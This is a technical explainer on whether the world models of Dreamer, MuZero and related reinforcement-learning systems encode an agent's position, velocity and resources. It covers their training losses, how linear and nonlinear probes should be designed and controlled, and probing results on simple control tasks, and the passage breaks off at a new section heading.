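# Decoding an agent's position, velocity and resources from the latent states of Dreamer and MuZero

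## Dreamer, MuZero and the state of the agent they control

Dreamer and MuZero are reinforcement-learning systems, which learn by trial and error which actions earn reward in a game or a simulated robot task. Each trains a neural network, called a world model, to predict the results of its actions, and uses those predictions to choose or practise its moves. DeepMind researchers introduced MuZero in 2019. The first version of Dreamer appeared the same year, and the fourth, Dreamer 4, in 2025.

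Dreamer and MuZero compress the situation at each time step into a vector of numbers, the latent state, and predict the next latent state from the current one and an action instead of predicting pixels directly. When such a model plays a video game from the screen alone, it receives only images, and nothing in them marks which pixels belong to the character it controls. The game program stores the agent's own state, which consists of its position, velocity and resources such as health, food, inventory or score, as ordinary numbers. To test whether the latent state also contains this information, researchers usually use a probe, a small model trained afterwards on frozen latent states to predict a known variable of the simulator.

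Here, an agent's "own state" means the state of the body it controls in a simulator. A system could represent that body in detail without holding any information about being a trained model with weights, developers and a training history. A car's navigation unit, for example, stores the car's position and speed, but this doesn't show that it represents being a navigation unit. Likewise, decoding coordinates from a latent state is evidence that the system represents the body, but not that it has self-knowledge.

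What a latent state keeps depends on what training penalises it for losing, so the architectures and their loss functions come first.

### Dreamer's recurrent state-space model

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model, and its latent state has two parts. The deterministic part $h_t$ is a running memory. The stochastic part $z_t$ is a sample from a set of categorical variables (think of a row of dice whose odds the network sets). At each time step the model first updates its memory from the previous latent state and the previous action $a_{t-1}$:

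$$h_t = f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The current image $x_t$ has played no part yet. It enters in the next step, when an encoder combines it with the memory to produce the posterior:

$$z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

A second network, the dynamics predictor, guesses the same variables without the image. Its guess is the prior:

$$\hat z_t \sim p_\phi(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

Three more networks, called heads, receive the pair $(h_t, z_t)$. The decoder reconstructs the model's input as $\hat x_t$, the reward head predicts the reward $\hat r_t$, and the continuation head outputs $\hat c_t$, a prediction of whether the episode continues.

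Dreamer has two kinds of latent state. An encoded latent contains $z_t$ from the posterior, so a real observation has just corrected it. An imagined latent contains $\hat z_t$ from the prior, and the model can repeatedly feed it back into the memory update with a new action, without any image. Dreamer trains its action-choosing network, the actor, on imagined sequences that start from encoded latents and run for 15 steps. After one imagined step, only $z$ differs from the real trajectory, because the memory $h$ is computed from the same encoded latent and the same action in both cases. From the second step on, $h$ also diverges from the real trajectory's memory.

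Training minimises a sum over time steps of three losses, with weights 1, 1 and 0.1. With $Q_t$ for the posterior distribution and $P_t$ for the prior, they are:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}} = -\sum_{y \,\in\, \{x_t,\, r_t,\, c_t\}} \ln p_\phi(y \mid h_t, z_t)$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(Q_t)\ \|\ P_t\,]\big)$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,Q_t\ \|\ \mathrm{sg}(P_t)\,]\big)$$

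The prediction loss is large when the heads get the image, the reward or the continuation flag wrong. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats what is inside it as fixed. The dynamics loss therefore moves the prior towards the posterior, and the representation loss moves the posterior, more gently, towards the prior. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), the paper on the previous version, explains that this second effect is meant to limit how much information the latent takes from each new image and to encourage the model to reuse what it already remembers.

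### What the image loss pays for

DreamerV2's decoder treats every pixel as a Gaussian variable with unit variance, and under that assumption the image term reduces to a sum of squared errors:

$$-\ln p_\phi(x_t \mid z_t,h_t) = \tfrac12 \sum_i (x_{t,i} - \hat x_{t,i})^2 + \text{constant}$$

DreamerV3 also uses a squared error. Every pixel has equal weight, so the error from leaving out an object grows with the object's area and with the square of its contrast against the background. In a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, a model that draws a 4 by 4 character in the wrong place gets at most 32 pixels wrong, 16 where the character should be and 16 where it was drawn. A brightness error of about 9% across the whole image adds as much to the loss as 32 completely wrong pixels. A model with limited capacity may well use it to reproduce the sky rather than the character.

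In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of image losses in general. To expose the problem, they built DMC-Subtle, a benchmark with shrunken task-critical objects. In one task, a robot arm has to reach a target a third of its usual size. They report substantial gains on DMC-Subtle for their own variant, which has no image loss. They designed the benchmark to penalise the weakness they set out to fix, and a small target is not the same as a small body. But a small game character, like a small target, covers few pixels and so contributes little to an image loss.

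However, the agent controls its own body, unlike a target or an enemy, and the action enters $h_t$ before the image does. The model can therefore predict roughly where the body will be from $h_t$ alone. Information that the prior predicts adds nothing to the representation loss, whereas an enemy that moves at random adds to it at every step. By this reasoning, encoding the agent's own position should add relatively little to the loss.

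The maximum in the two KL losses makes them slightly less strict, because neither provides a gradient when the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). If the prior spreads its probability evenly over $n$ outcomes and the image then shows which one occurred, the divergence is $\ln n$ nats, which is 0.69 for two outcomes and 1.10 for three. The losses therefore don't correct a prior that is split evenly between two positions, provided it predicts everything else correctly.

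Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on 14 tasks while preventing either the image reconstruction signal or the reward and value prediction signals from shaping its latent state (value is expected future reward). Performance depended mainly on reconstruction. The experiment measured task scores and did not test whether the agent's coordinates can be decoded from the latent state, but it makes the image loss the natural place to look for an explanation of what that state contains.

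### Versions without a decoder, and Dreamer 4

Recent variants drop the image loss, and for them the argument above lapses. *MuDreamer* (2024) is one: it starts from the observation that Dreamer's pixel reconstruction forces all information about the observations through the model's hidden state, and then trains without it. R2-Dreamer keeps DreamerV3's other losses and replaces reconstruction with a comparison between two vectors, the image encoder's output $e_t$ and a linear projection $k_t$ of the latent state. From a batch of examples Morihira and colleagues compute the matrix $C$ of correlations between the features of the two vectors, and minimise

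$$\mathcal L_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum penalises each feature of the projected latent for failing to track its counterpart in the encoder's output. The second penalises correlation with all the others, so that the features do not repeat one another. Because the method standardises every feature first, a feature that represents a tiny object counts as much as one that represents the background. However, the loss cannot force the encoder to have a feature for the tiny object.

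Dreamer 4 keeps the reconstruction objective but uses it to train a separate network. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first train a video tokenizer, a network that compresses each frame and decodes it again, on reconstruction error alone. They then freeze it and train a transformer to predict the tokenizer's outputs from earlier outputs and actions. They add reward and policy heads after that. The transformer's access to earlier frames replaces the recurrent $h_t$ as the model's memory. "The latent state" of Dreamer 4 can therefore mean either the tokenizer's output or the transformer's activations, and a probe result on one is weak evidence about the other. The tokenizer also never receives an action or a reward during training. In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), who use a 350-million-parameter model built on the Dreamer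 4 recipe, point out that the tokenizer's output therefore has no explicit mechanism to separate what the agent controls from what it does not. The output may still contain the information needed to tell them apart, since the tokenizer turns each 224-by-224-pixel frame into 4,096 numbers, which leaves plenty of room for it.

### MuZero's three functions

MuZero has no decoder at all. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build the model from a representation function $h_\theta$, a dynamics function $g_\theta$ and a prediction function $f_\theta$. (The letter $h$ has nothing to do with Dreamer's memory.)

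$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad \mathbf p^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The representation function turns past observations into a first latent state $s^0$. The dynamics function takes a latent state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function takes any latent state and computes a policy $\mathbf p$ (a probability for each action) and a value $v$. To pick a move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search over these latent states. It tries out sequences of actions inside the model and follows the promising ones further, using 50 simulations per move in Atari games and 800 in board games.

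For training, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first moment and unrolls the dynamics function for $K$ steps along the actions that the agent really took. The loss compares the predictions at every step with what happened:

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \big( E^{\text{reward}}_k + E^{\text{policy}}_k + E^{\text{value}}_k \big) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Each $E_k$ is the error of one prediction at step $k$. The errors measure how far the model's reward is from the observed reward, its policy from the tree search's policy, and its value from a target value. In Atari, that target is ten steps of real reward plus the search's estimate of everything after them. The last term only keeps the weights small. Schrittwieser and colleagues set $K$ to 5.

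No term in the loss involves the observation, and the paper says that the latent need not contain enough information to reconstruct it or match the environment's true state. But if two situations receive the same $s^0$, the model makes the same predictions for them after every sequence of actions, which raises the loss whenever the recorded rewards, search policies or value targets differ. The two situations therefore need different latents if some sequence of up to five actions, familiar from training, leads from them to different rewards, policies or values. Otherwise they may share one.

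In a game where past points don't affect play, the score on the screen doesn't help predict future reward, so MuZero's latent can discard it. But keeping the score in Dreamer's latent still helps to reconstruct the screen's pixels. MuZero's latent needs to encode the character's position only as far as it affects what to do next, so it might hold the distance and direction of the nearest danger instead of coordinates. It needs to encode health only where losing some would lower the expected reward, so full and nearly full health could have the same representation.

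### Value equivalence

The name for this aim is value equivalence: a model has the property if it predicts rewards and values correctly, whether or not it preserves the full state. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the formal version, which goes back to work by Grimm and colleagues. Choose a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ that assign a number to each state. A model is value equivalent of order $k$ if, for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal V$, it computes the correct $k$-step Bellman update, which is the expected reward over $k$ steps plus the discounted number assigned to the state reached at the end:

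$$(\mathcal T_\pi^k v)(s) = \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_i + \gamma^k v(s_k)\ \Big|\ s_0 = s\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The more policies $\Pi$ contains, the more the model has to predict correctly and the less information it can discard. MuZero learns from data collected by its own earlier policies, so in practice $\Pi$ is narrow. He and colleagues found that its predictions were less accurate for policies that differed more from those earlier ones.

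Value equivalence permits a model to lose information about the agent's own state but does not require it to. A perfect copy of the simulator, including the agent's coordinates, is also value equivalent. Experiments are therefore needed to determine what information about the agent's state MuZero's latents keep.

MuZero also differs from Dreamer in how it trains the latents it unrolls. If MuZero encodes the situation at time $t$ and applies its dynamics function twice, the result describes the same moment as a latent freshly encoded at time $t+2$. He and colleagues write these two latents as $z_t^2$ and $z_{t+2}^0$. Dreamer's dynamics loss directly compares its equivalents of the two, one step ahead. MuZero is trained only to predict the right reward, policy and value from each latent, without comparing them, so the unrolled latent could store the character's position in a different form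 from the encoded one, or not store it at all, without any penalty.

### How much observation each variable takes

Some variables describing the agent's own state are visible in a single frame, such as a health bar or, on a fixed screen like that of most Atari games, the character's position. Velocity takes at least two frames because it is a change of position over time. Other variables can be known only by adding up past movement. The standard example is map position under an egocentric view, where the picture is always centred on the agent and shows no coordinates.

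Resources can fall under any of these headings, and sometimes the agent receives them directly as numbers. In the Minecraft experiments of Hafner and colleagues, DreamerV3 received a first-person image of 64 by 64 pixels together with numbers for health, hunger and breath and counts for more than 400 inventory items. Dreamer reconstructs such numbers as well as the image, after compressing them with the function $\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$. A probe that finds health in the latent has therefore found something the latent was explicitly trained to reproduce. Because of the compression, small errors in large counts add little to the loss. With a squared error on the compressed scale, mistaking 1 item for 0 adds about 200 times as much as mistaking 20 for 19.

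MuZero's representation function for Atari takes in the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions at once, so its input contains everything needed to compute velocity. DreamerV3 encodes one image at a time, so velocity has to come through the memory $h_t$. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) makes the more general point that the recurrent state lets a model retain what a single observation may not show. Dreamer's dynamics loss encourages the memory to retain velocity, because a prior that encodes a body's position but not its velocity will predict the next position badly, and the loss penalizes this above the 1-nat threshold. MuZero's training again encourages the model to encode velocity only where it affects the outcome, as it does for a lander about to touch the ground.

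Map position is the hardest of these variables to hold. If $d_i$ is the agent's displacement at step $i$, its position is

$$p_t = p_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} d_i$$

and each estimated displacement brings its own error. When the errors are independent, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of the sum grows as $\sigma\sqrt t$, which makes it ten times the single-step error after 100 steps. Landmarks can correct it, but only if the model remembers where they were. Nor does the starting point $p_0$ appear in any image, so at best the model knows where it is relative to where it began.

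The training losses do little to encourage an agent to add up its movements. To predict the next egocentric image, Dreamer mostly needs the current surroundings and the action, and absolute position helps only when the agent returns to a place it has left. DreamerV3 trains on sequences of 64 steps that start from stored latent states, so its memory can carry older information, but the training signal does not reach back past the start of a sequence to improve what was stored earlier. In Atari, MuZero computes $s^0$ afresh from those 32 frames at every move and keeps no latent from the previous move. It can therefore add up movements only within that window, and any other information about position has to come from what is visible on the screen. DreamerV3's Minecraft agent does carry its latent state from step to step, but its listed inputs include no coordinates, so any map position in that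 state would have to come from adding up its steps or recognising places it has been.

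## How a probe reads out the agent's state, and what its score shows

Careless probing can make a variable look well encoded when it isn't, or poorly encoded when it is. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) describes one careful protocol in detail and applies it to DreamerV3 and to two world models without image reconstruction, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, in three simulated control tasks. One is CartPole, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it.

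### Recording the latents

The researcher first runs the simulator and stores the image, the action and the true state at every time step. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps for each task. They then passed the recordings through the trained world model and paired each latent with the true state from the same time step. The model's weights stay frozen because otherwise the probe's error would train the model to encode the position, and the probe would find information that its own training had put there.

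For DreamerV3, one also has to decide which numbers to use as the latent, because the stochastic part is a random sample. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider combined the memory $h_t$ with the probabilities from which the model draws that sample, 1,536 numbers in all. This keeps sampling noise out of the probe's error.

A recurrent model has to receive the images in their original order, together with the actions, from the start of an episode. If a researcher shuffled the images and encoded each one separately, $h_t$ would hold no history, and a probe would fail on velocity and map position even if the model could normally remember them. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested a similar loss of history in TD-MPC2 and LeWM, which normally take in three frames at once. When they retrained both models on single frames from CartPole, the error of the decoded velocity rose from 10–11% of a no-information baseline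 to about 130%. Once the latents are saved, their order does not matter to an ordinary probe, which receives one at a time.

Next, the researcher divides the data into a training set and a test set. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so each episode has to go entirely into one set or the other. If the researcher instead shuffles all frames and puts 80% of them in the training set, about 96% of test frames will have an immediate neighbour in the training set, because both neighbours land in the test set only about 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A flexible probe can then score well by reproducing the neighbour's label. *LITcoder* (2025), which describes a software library for predicting brain scans, reports that shuffled splits inflate scores in this way.

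Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider put 80% of the episodes in the training set and the rest in the test set. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two other world models, IRIS (a transformer that predicts image tokens) and DIAMOND (a diffusion model that generates frames), on 10,000 frames each from the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Zhang used five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention keeping each episode within a single fold, so some of those scores may be too high. Even separate episodes can contain the same frames if the game always starts the same way. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) probed image encoders on 22 games, so they also made sure that no test example duplicated a training example.

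### Linear and nonlinear probes

The usual linear probe is a ridge regression. Let each row of the matrix $Z$ be one latent, rescaled so that every feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $y$ be the vector of true values of one variable, minus their mean. Ridge regression chooses the weights $w$ that minimise $\lVert y - Zw\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$, and the solution has a closed form:

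$$\hat w = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top y$$

The prediction for a new latent is a weighted sum of its features plus the mean. The constant $\lambda$ penalises large weights, because the regression could otherwise fit noise when there are many correlated features. Zhang set $\lambda$ to 1.0, *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) set it to 0.0001, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used ordinary least squares ($\lambda = 0$).

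The nonlinear probe is a small neural network (an MLP). Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained a separate one for each state variable, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. With DreamerV3's 1,536 numbers as input, each network has about 205,000 weights, compared with 1,537 for the linear probe.

If the linear probe and the MLP both score well, the variable lies along a straight direction in the latent space. If only the MLP does, the information is there but encoded nonlinearly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this by passing CartPole's true state through a fixed, invertible nonlinear function, which preserves all the information. The nonlinear probe kept an R² of 1, but the linear probe did poorly. Zhang found a similar case in a late layer of DIAMOND, where the linear probe scored −0.27 on the horizontal position of Breakout's ball and the MLP scored 0.91.

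A low linear score is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost a variable. The networks that read the latent in Dreamer and MuZero are also nonlinear, so they could use a variable encoded nonlinearly. But a high MLP score can mislead too, because a large enough probe can compute the variable itself. Given enough data, it could compute the character's position from the raw image, which "contains" that position in the same sense. This is the reason to keep the nonlinear probe small and report both scores.

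### R² and error in metres

On the held-out episodes, the standard score for a continuous variable is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar y$ the mean of the true values. The score is negative when the probe does worse than guessing the mean. Some papers hide this. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), which probes several models including a Dreamer baseline, reports every negative R² as 0. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* reports an R² of −6.14 for a deliberately broken model, and with clipping a reader couldn't tell that from a harmless 0.

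R² has no units, so it says nothing about whether the probe is off by a millimetre or a metre. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report the mean absolute error in centimetres, degrees or metres per second. For angles they predict the sine and cosine separately and recombine them, because 359° and 1° are neighbours although the numbers are far apart. They also divide the error by that of a shared baseline:

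$$\epsilon = 100 \times \frac{\text{error of the probe}}{\text{error of a probe trained on shuffled targets}}$$

The baseline has learned nothing useful about the variable, so an error of 100% is roughly no better than guessing. If the errors have about the same bell shape as the variable, an error of $\epsilon$% corresponds to an R² of $1 - (\epsilon/100)^2$. For example, an error of 10% corresponds to an R² of 0.99.

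A constructed example shows why R² and the physical error belong together. A probe reads a robot's position along a track with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.10 m. The robot first moves at random, and its position has a standard deviation of 1 m. Then a trained policy takes over and keeps the robot near the middle of the track, with a standard deviation of 0.12 m. The two scores are

$$1 - \frac{0.10^2}{1^2} = 0.99 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - \frac{0.10^2}{0.12^2} \approx 0.31$$

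The probe's error is about 10 cm on both datasets. Under the trained policy, however, always guessing the middle of the track gives an error of only 12 cm. The probe improves on that guess by just 2 cm, which gives an R² of 0.31. An error of 10 cm sounds good for either dataset, and an R² of 0.31 sounds like a failure of the model. Papers should also report the variable's spread, because both scores are misleading without it.

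### The agent's own play and random play

The example also shows that a probe's score depends on which player generated the data. When the agent stays within a narrow range of positions, the same prediction error gives a lower R², but classification accuracy rises. If the agent spends 90% of its time in one room, a probe that always names that room is right 90% of the time.

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured the effect on small recurrent agents (neither Dreamer nor MuZero). Each agent saw a stream of symbols, chose about half of them itself, and earned a reward if a hidden machine driven by those symbols ended in the right state. Allchin probed the network for the hidden state and scored it by recovery, which corrects for guessing the most common state:

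$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority share}}{1 - \text{majority share}}$$

On one task, where the hidden state is the remainder when a binary number is divided by 5, recovery from the same frozen network was 0.48 on the agent's own play and 0.26 on random play. Across 153 other machines, ten passed the 0.5 threshold on the agent's own play but failed it on random play, and four did the reverse. The agents had visited at least 93% of the states on average, so the difference came mainly from how often they visited each one.

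Random play rarely gets far into a game, so its data may contain no examples of a full inventory or a late level. It may also take the model into situations that were rare in training. Data from the agent's own policy shows what the latents hold in the states the agent reaches, and data from random play shows whether the same encoding works elsewhere. Anand and colleagues collected both and found similar trends, with their trained agent taking a random action 20% of the time for variety. They also dropped variables that hardly changed, since those are easy to guess. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used random but smoothly varying actions, with bursts of high energy and a wide spread of starting positions, to cover as many states as possible.

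### Five controls

Fitting the same probe to the raw pixels tests whether it can recover a variable without the model. In Breakout, Zhang's linear probe recovered the position of the player's paddle with an R² of 0.9989 from raw pixels and 0.9994 from IRIS's latents. The pixel score is high because the paddle moves along one row against a plain background, so a sum of that row's pixels, each weighted by its column, gives its position. The latent score therefore shows that IRIS kept the paddle's position, but not that it had to compute it.

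For the ball's horizontal position, the probe scored −1.31 from pixels but 0.85 from IRIS. Some of that gap may be due to the pixel probe overfitting, since a 64-by-64 image has at least 4,096 pixel values and each round of cross-validation had only 8,000 training frames. For velocity, a fair comparison would give the pixel probe a stack of as many frames as the model received.

A probe can succeed on an untrained network because random weights don't necessarily destroy the information in an image. Anand and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. On average, guessing the most common value scored 0.14, an untrained encoder 0.44, an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the image 0.40, and an encoder trained directly on the labels 0.82. Without the untrained encoder for comparison, the autoencoder's 0.40 against 0.14 for guessing would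 have looked like clear evidence of learning. For the position of the agent's own character, the autoencoder scored 0.32 and the untrained encoder 0.31.

In Zhang's experiment, the untrained model scored −1.14 on the paddle, so the result depends heavily on the architecture and the probe. A control for DreamerV3 should be an untrained DreamerV3, because its memory would still combine recent images and actions, and a probe might decode some information about velocity from them.

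**Shuffled labels.** This control guards against mistaking the probe's capacity for the model's knowledge. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with a language model and gave each word in the vocabulary a random label. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. An MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The MLP could evidently memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% says little about the representation. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the real and the random score the probe's selectivity. (Zhang uses "selectivity gap" for something else, the MLP's R² minus the linear probe's.)

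The control works differently for world models. Words recur in the test set, so memorising their random labels raises a probe's score, whereas a continuous latent almost never recurs exactly. When whole episodes are held out, shuffled labels should give an R² near zero, and a clearly positive score would suggest a leak between training and test data. Zhang's shuffled scores were around −0.5, a sign that the linear probe was fitting noise.

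A probe can score well on a variable that changes steadily during an episode even if the latent contains only a step counter. Food, for example, runs down over time, and an agent that always sets off in the same direction gets further from its starting point. Learned encoders can capture time much better than position. In Anand and colleagues' comparison of training methods, an encoder trained with contrastive predictive coding on Boxing, an Atari game with a clock on the screen, scored 0.79 on the clock, 0.19 on the player's horizontal position and 0.04 on the vertical position.

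The simplest check is to predict the variable from the step number alone. A stricter check subtracts the average value at each time step and probes what is left. Studies of other sequence models do the same job by shuffling labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles them only among states at the same position in the sequence. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps the labels of whole sequences, which preserves the typical course over time but breaks the link to the individual sequence. On one task, its control probes scored about 0.24, the same as predicting from position alone, while its real probes reached 1.000.

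Dreamer's memory receives every action, so it could estimate the body's position by adding up commands, without using the images. This would work well in TwoRoom, an arena with a dividing wall and a door that is covered in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWM. The agent's displacement there equals a fixed speed times the sum of its actions. The reproduction found a correlation of about 0.997 between the true position and a linear probe's reading. LeWM computes its latent from the image, so the shortcut doesn't cast doubt on that result, but it would if the probe read Dreamer's $h_t$.

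The control probe predicts the agent's position from its starting position and past actions. If it does as well as the probe on the latents, the latent probe's high score doesn't show that the model uses images to track the agent's position. The useful frames for this comparison are those in which a wall stops the agent, because the sum of its movement commands keeps growing while its position stays the same.

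### Reconstruction decoders as probes

A researcher can also train a decoder on the frozen latents to redraw the whole image. This kind of probe doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand which variables to look for. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) does this for a model trained partly to infer the action from two successive latents. When the actions could move a triangular agent but not turn it, the decoder drew a blurred blob in the right place, because the latent had kept the agent's position but lost its orientation. When the actions could also turn the agent, the drawing was sharp and correctly oriented.

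However, decoded images are harder to score than coordinates. A strong decoder can fill in what is usually on the screen even when the latent doesn't contain it. It can also omit a small character whose position a ridge regression would recover, because its pixel loss, like Dreamer's, favours large objects.

A decoder trained jointly with the model answers a different question, because its error changes the latents themselves. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added one to MuZero and minimised

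$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d L_{\text{decoder}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{consistency}}$$

The consistency term, used only for the Atari games, pulls unrolled latents towards encoded ones. $\lambda_d$ was set to 1 for board games and 25 for Atari. The decoder didn't change playing strength much overall. Average scores with and without it were 359 and 383 in Breakout and 19.7 and 20.1 in Pong, though the gap was larger in Ms. Pacman, at 4,529 and 3,733. But similar scores don't show that the latents are similar. Training with the decoder rewards this MuZero for storing what the screen looks like, which standard training doesn't, so its pictures are at best indirect evidence about standard MuZero. Dreamer's decoder is also jointly trained, but it is part of the standard model, so its pictures show what ordinary Dreamer latents contain.

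### What a high score leaves open

If a probe scores well on held-out episodes and beats all five controls, then a probe of that kind can recover the variable from the latents in situations like those in the test set. *Excess Separability* (2026), summarizing the probing literature, notes that a low score is only weak evidence that the variable is absent, because another probe or another layer might succeed.

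A high probe score does not show that the model uses the variable in its own predictions. The probe and the model are trained separately, so the probe's success shows only a correlation (Belinkov 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, for example, four working versions of LeWM had almost the same R² for the simulator's state (0.89 or 0.90) on a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. To find out whether a model relies on a variable, researchers have to edit the latent and compare the effect with that of an equally large edit in a random direction.

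A probe also can't show that the model treats the decoded body as its own. In Pong, Zhang fitted one probe to the player's paddle and another to the opponent's, using labels from the game's memory. Zhang already knew which paddle was which, so both probes could score a perfect 1 even if nothing in the latent state indicated which paddle responds to the agent's actions.

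## Position and velocity in simple control tasks

In simple simulated control tasks, a probe can recover the controlled body's position from DreamerV3's latents almost exactly, and its velocity somewhat less precisely. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found this when they applied the protocol described above to DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three tasks. They trained each model both on rendered images and on the simulator's own state variables, with four random seeds per combination, for 72 models in total. The state-trained models receive positions and velocities directly, so the extra error of the pixel-trained models shows how much accuracy is lost by inferring them from images.

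### The models and the tasks

TD-MPC2 is the model in this study most similar to MuZero. Like MuZero, it learns to predict rewards and values and chooses actions by planning ahead in latent space. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng et al., 2026) groups the two together because reward signals shape the latents of both. But TD-MPC2 also trains its predicted latents to match the encoded ones, which standard MuZero does not, so its results may not carry over to MuZero.

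*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduced LeWM, which learns without rewards. Its encoder turns each frame into a latent of 192 numbers, and a predictor estimates the next frame's latent from the preceding latents and the action. Prediction would be trivial if every frame had the same latent, so a second loss term prevents this by pushing the latents towards a Gaussian distribution.

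In Pendulum, a motor turns a rod that has to swing up and balance. In CartPole, a motor pushes a cart along a rail while a pole hinged to the cart swings freely. In Reacher, two motors move a two-link arm whose tip has to touch a small, randomly placed target. The simulator describes these tasks with three, five and six numbers, respectively. All three are deterministic, and none includes resources. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose these simple tasks because a model that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on harder ones, but they point out that success on them wouldn't show that a model can handle harder tasks.

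The three models also learned from different data. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from up to a million steps of their own play. LeWM learned from 2,000 recorded episodes per task, half from random play and half from a trained TD-MPC2 agent. The main probing set is the random play described earlier, although the appendix on probing also lists episodes from an expert policy. Because random play makes up half of LeWM's training data, small differences between the three models are weak evidence about their architectures.

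### Errors in position and velocity

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that, in most conditions, the nonlinear probes' position error was 0–7% of the shuffled-label control's, with little difference between pixel-trained and state-trained models. Velocity error was 3–22% of the control's and was much lower for state-trained models.

These percentage errors can be roughly converted to distances and angles. During data collection, a soft constraint kept CartPole's cart within about 0.85 m of the centre. If the cart's positions were spread evenly over that range, always guessing the centre would be off by 42.5 cm on average. A 1% error would then be about 4 mm, and a 7% error about 3 cm. For an angle spread evenly around the circle, a blind guess would be off by 90° on average, so a 7% error would be about 6°.

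The velocity errors are larger than these, but by the approximate conversion given earlier, an error of 22% still corresponds to an R² of about 0.95, so the latents contain most of the information about velocity. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider write that pixel-based models "struggle to recover velocity", which is fair as a comparison with state-trained models.

They give exact velocity errors for CartPole, averaged over the cart and the pole. The table includes the experiments in which they removed or supplied velocity information:

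| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 2.28% | 1.18% | 0.73% |
| Images, standard setup | 9.51% | 11.45% | 10.16% |
| Images plus true velocity | 8.06% | 1.90% | 1.29% |
| Single frame | – | 130.61% | 130.39% |
| Single frame plus true velocity | – | 1.81% | 1.28% |

With standard image input, the error is about 4 times that of the state-trained version for DreamerV3, 10 times for TD-MPC2 and 14 times for LeWM.

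Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Because one image doesn't show velocity, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, a follow-up from the same group, require the encoder to receive enough consecutive frames that no two states produce the same sequence. With three frames, the simplest estimate of velocity is

$$v_t \approx \frac{x_t - x_{t-2}}{2\,\Delta t}$$

In CartPole, $\Delta t$ is 0.02 seconds. If each position estimate has an independent error of 4 mm, the difference between two estimates is off by about 5.7 mm. Dividing by 0.04 seconds, or two time steps, gives a velocity error of about 14 cm per second, which is substantial even though the position error hardly matters. A state-trained model avoids this calculation because it receives the velocity directly.

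DreamerV3's memory also receives the actions, so the velocity decoded by the probe may partly be an estimate based on past motor commands. Actions alone would predict velocity poorly in Pendulum and CartPole, where gravity also causes motion and the starting angle varies. They would predict it better in Reacher, where an arm at rest stays still until a motor moves it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider do not describe a probe on actions alone, so their results do not show how much of DreamerV3's velocity information comes from the images.

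They also do not describe probing raw pixels or an untrained network, so the low position errors do not show that training made position easier to decode.

### Removing and supplying velocity

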